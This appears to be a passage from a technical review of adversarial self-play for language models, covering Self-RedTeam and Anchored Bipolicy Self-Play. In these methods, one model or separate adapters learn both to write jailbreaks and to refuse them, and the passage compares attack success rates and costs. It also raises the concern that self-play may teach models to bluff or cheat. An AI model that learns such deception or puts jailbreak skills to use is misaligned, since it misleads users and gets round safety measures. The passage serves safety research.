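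*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains one network this way on a zero-sum word game. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it without realising, while the defender tries to guess it. A frozen copy of the model generates the games by playing both sides, and each role has its own loss, computed only on that role's lines. The rules determine the winner, so there is no judge to exploit.

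Learning from lost games sometimes made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability, so Cheng and colleagues trained each role only on the games it had won, which meant that no single game updated the weights for both roles. To keep training stable, they also used a KL penalty and mixed in ordinary instruction data. The average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 50.2 after imitating GPT-4's play to 52.6 after three rounds of self-play. With a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan model, the average rose from 55.5 to 56.8. A shared network can therefore learn from exactly opposed rewards, at least with these precautions.

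### The argument that sharing weakens the attacker

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) argues that crediting each role separately isn't enough. It analyses Self-RedTeam, in which one network learns both to write jailbreaks and to resist them. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. The paper argues that this teaches the model to avoid attacks it already handles, without leading it to stronger ones. When an attack succeeds, the update reinforces the attack while changing the same weights to remove the weakness it exploited.

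La Malfa and colleagues also estimate how a defender update affects the attacker. To a first approximation, an update of size η changes the attacker's objective by η times the inner product of the two roles' gradients. The roles can therefore no longer improve independently. They call the result self-consistency and describe it as a stagnant middle ground in which both roles suffer.

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter. Each adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Each role's updates change only its own adapter, but the attacker and defender still affect each other through the text they write.

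Part of the argument applies equally to separate models. A separate attacker would also make failed attacks less likely and successful ones more likely, and a separate defender would do the same with its responses. Sharing weights causes a problem only if changing the model's behaviour under one prompt also changes it under the other. La Malfa and colleagues assume this link when they write both policies as the same π, leaving out the role instructions "without loss of generality". But those instructions let one network behave in two ways. In the toy game, leaving them out amounts to setting c to 1. The actual overlap has to be measured, but they argue from the equations instead.

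### Results at three sizes

La Malfa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and compared them with Self-RedTeam models on seven measures of how well a model refuses harmful requests. The first three columns of results below show attack success, so lower is better. The next column counts the refusal measures on which each trained version beat the other, and the last column shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and mathematics.

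| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Refusal measures won | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 94.9% | 67.7% | 24.1% | – | 74.5% |
| 3B, shared weights | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% | 0 | 67.1% |
| 3B, separate adapters | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% | 7 | 73.8% |
| 7B, original | 89.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% | – | 85.0% |
| 7B, shared weights | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% | 3 | 81.8% |
| 7B, separate adapters | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% | 3 | 84.7% |
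| 14B, original | 84.5% | 64.7% | 11.9% | – | 87.4% |
| 14B, shared weights | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% | 5 | 87.8% |
| 14B, separate adapters | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% | 2 | 87.4% |

Separate adapters did better than shared weights on all seven refusal measures at 3 billion parameters and tied overall at 7 billion, but shared weights did better on five of the seven at 14 billion. One possible explanation is that larger networks have more room to keep the roles apart. Another is that small adapters limit what a large model can learn.

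The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Self-RedTeam trains all the weights while ABS trains only the adapters. Adapters change the model less, which might by itself explain why the smaller ABS models kept more of their reasoning ability. A better control would be to train one shared adapter in both roles.

The two methods performed similarly on harmless requests. La Malfa and colleagues write that the 7B adapter answered 91.5% of XSTest's benign requests, more than the original model's 91.2%. But their main table gives 88.4%, just below the shared model's 88.8%, and lists 91.5% as the share of harmful XSTest requests that the adapter refused. The 91.5% in the text is probably a copying error.

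Some adapters also collapsed during training, typically producing nothing but exclamation marks. A 7B run with rank-32 adapters looked normal at step 50, but by step 100 it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's benign requests and had an attack success rate of 98.4% on HarmBench. If it too was producing only exclamation marks, HarmBench's scoring counted nonsense as harmful help. The published 7B results use rank-16 adapters, which didn't collapse.

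The attackers' results support the theory better. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise, sent the results to the original Qwen model, and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. The shared-weight attackers succeeded 18% of the time at 3B and 9% at 7B, compared with 35% and 24% for the separate-adapter attackers. When each method's attackers faced the other method's defenders, the shared-weight attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, while the separate-adapter attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B.

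At 3B, part of this gap arose because the shared model often didn't write an attack and instead produced an instruction, such as a request to make the prompt more detailed. At 7B its attacks were coherent but short, averaging 90 tokens compared with 251 for the adapter. However, the 7B adapter's stronger attacks didn't produce a clearly better defender, since the refusal measures were evenly split. Sharing weights may weaken the attacker, but this weakness may not be what limits the defender.

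### Evidence from other shared networks

The debate experiments are hard to reconcile with the claim that opposed rewards make a shared network stagnate. Kenton and colleagues trained all the weights of one policy to play two roles, which split the judge's votes. The solver's accuracy rose and then held steady, and the critic was so strong that it needed a word limit. But they needed a lower learning rate and did not test separate weights, so debate might have worked better with two networks.

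Interference also appears between roles that cooperate. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a searcher and an answer-writer to work together, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A shared adapter did slightly better at first, which suggests that each role benefited from the other's training. Separate adapters later overtook it, and their lead grew as the roles specialised. The roles had different tasks but no conflict of interest, so opposed rewards can't be the only source of interference.

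Some of the disadvantage of sharing weights may come from how much each role counts in the loss. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) found that averaging the loss over sequences gave one role, an aggregator, a disproportionate share of the gradient at the expense of the roles that solve the problems. A shared policy needed 281 steps to reach 90% of the gain used for comparison, but 136 with a reweighted loss. Separate policies needed 109, though that figure comes from a different pairing and so isn't strictly comparable. Developers who see a shared network learning slowly could therefore try reweighting the roles before adding a second model.

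### What each arrangement costs

The main argument for sharing weights is that it saves memory. Training a network commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running statistics. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, and two separate models need about 224. A frozen weight needs only 2 bytes, so a frozen 7-billion-parameter base with the 80 million adapter parameters that La Malfa and colleagues list for their rank-16 model needs about 15 gigabytes. These estimates exclude the memory for the text being processed and for any reference model. La Malfa and colleagues trained the 14B model in about five hours on three H200 GPUs.

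Separate models also double the number of settings to tune. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training several roles together, lists extra computation and optimisation among the drawbacks of full separation. As a compromise, it offers partial sharing, in which related roles share a network. For example, two kinds of attacker could share one network while the defender uses another.

Sharing weights between the two roles lengthens training. Debate took more steps than single-player training to reach peak accuracy, partly because the two roles split each batch. Kenton and colleagues add that multi-player training makes the software more complicated and reinforcement learning harder in general. Giving each role its own network would remove the interference between the roles, but both would still need training data.

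The least obvious drawback of sharing weights is that the defender also learns to attack. A developer who trains separate models or adapters can delete the attacker before release, but a shared network keeps both skills. The Self-RedTeam attackers that succeeded 18% and 9% of the time in the test above were the defender networks with a different prompt. La Malfa and colleagues don't report how often the original Qwen model succeeds as an attacker, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from training.

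Cheng and colleagues raise a similar concern about their word game. They don't know whether their models learned to bluff or cheat to win, and they urge developers to check models trained by self-play for such habits. For a model meant to be honest, it matters whether a habit learned in one role appears in others. A simple check would be to ask the model the same questions before and after self-play, without a role prompt, and count the deceptive answers.

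| Design choice | What it steadies | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Stops the outward spiral in the toy game | Endless circling; overreaction if each turn is long |
| KL penalty | Damps circling and limits drift | A biased equilibrium; little improvement if too strong |
| Lower learning rate | Slows the spiral | More steps; may only delay the failure |
| Keeping an average of past weights | Cancels out circling in the toy game | Fails if the players diverge; outdated opponents if used during training |
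| Mixing in past opponents | Preserves defences against old strategies | More storage and computation; effort spent on obsolete opponents |
| Extrapolation | Turns circling into convergence in the toy game | Extra gradient calculations; little testing on language models |
| Fully shared weights | Saves memory and keeps the players evenly matched | Interference; a weaker attacker; a released model that can attack |
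| Two full models | Removes interference between the roles' updates | Twice the memory and more tuning; one player may outgrow the other |
| Frozen base with an adapter per role | Keeps the roles apart cheaply and protects general ability | Occasional collapse; possibly too little capacity in large models |
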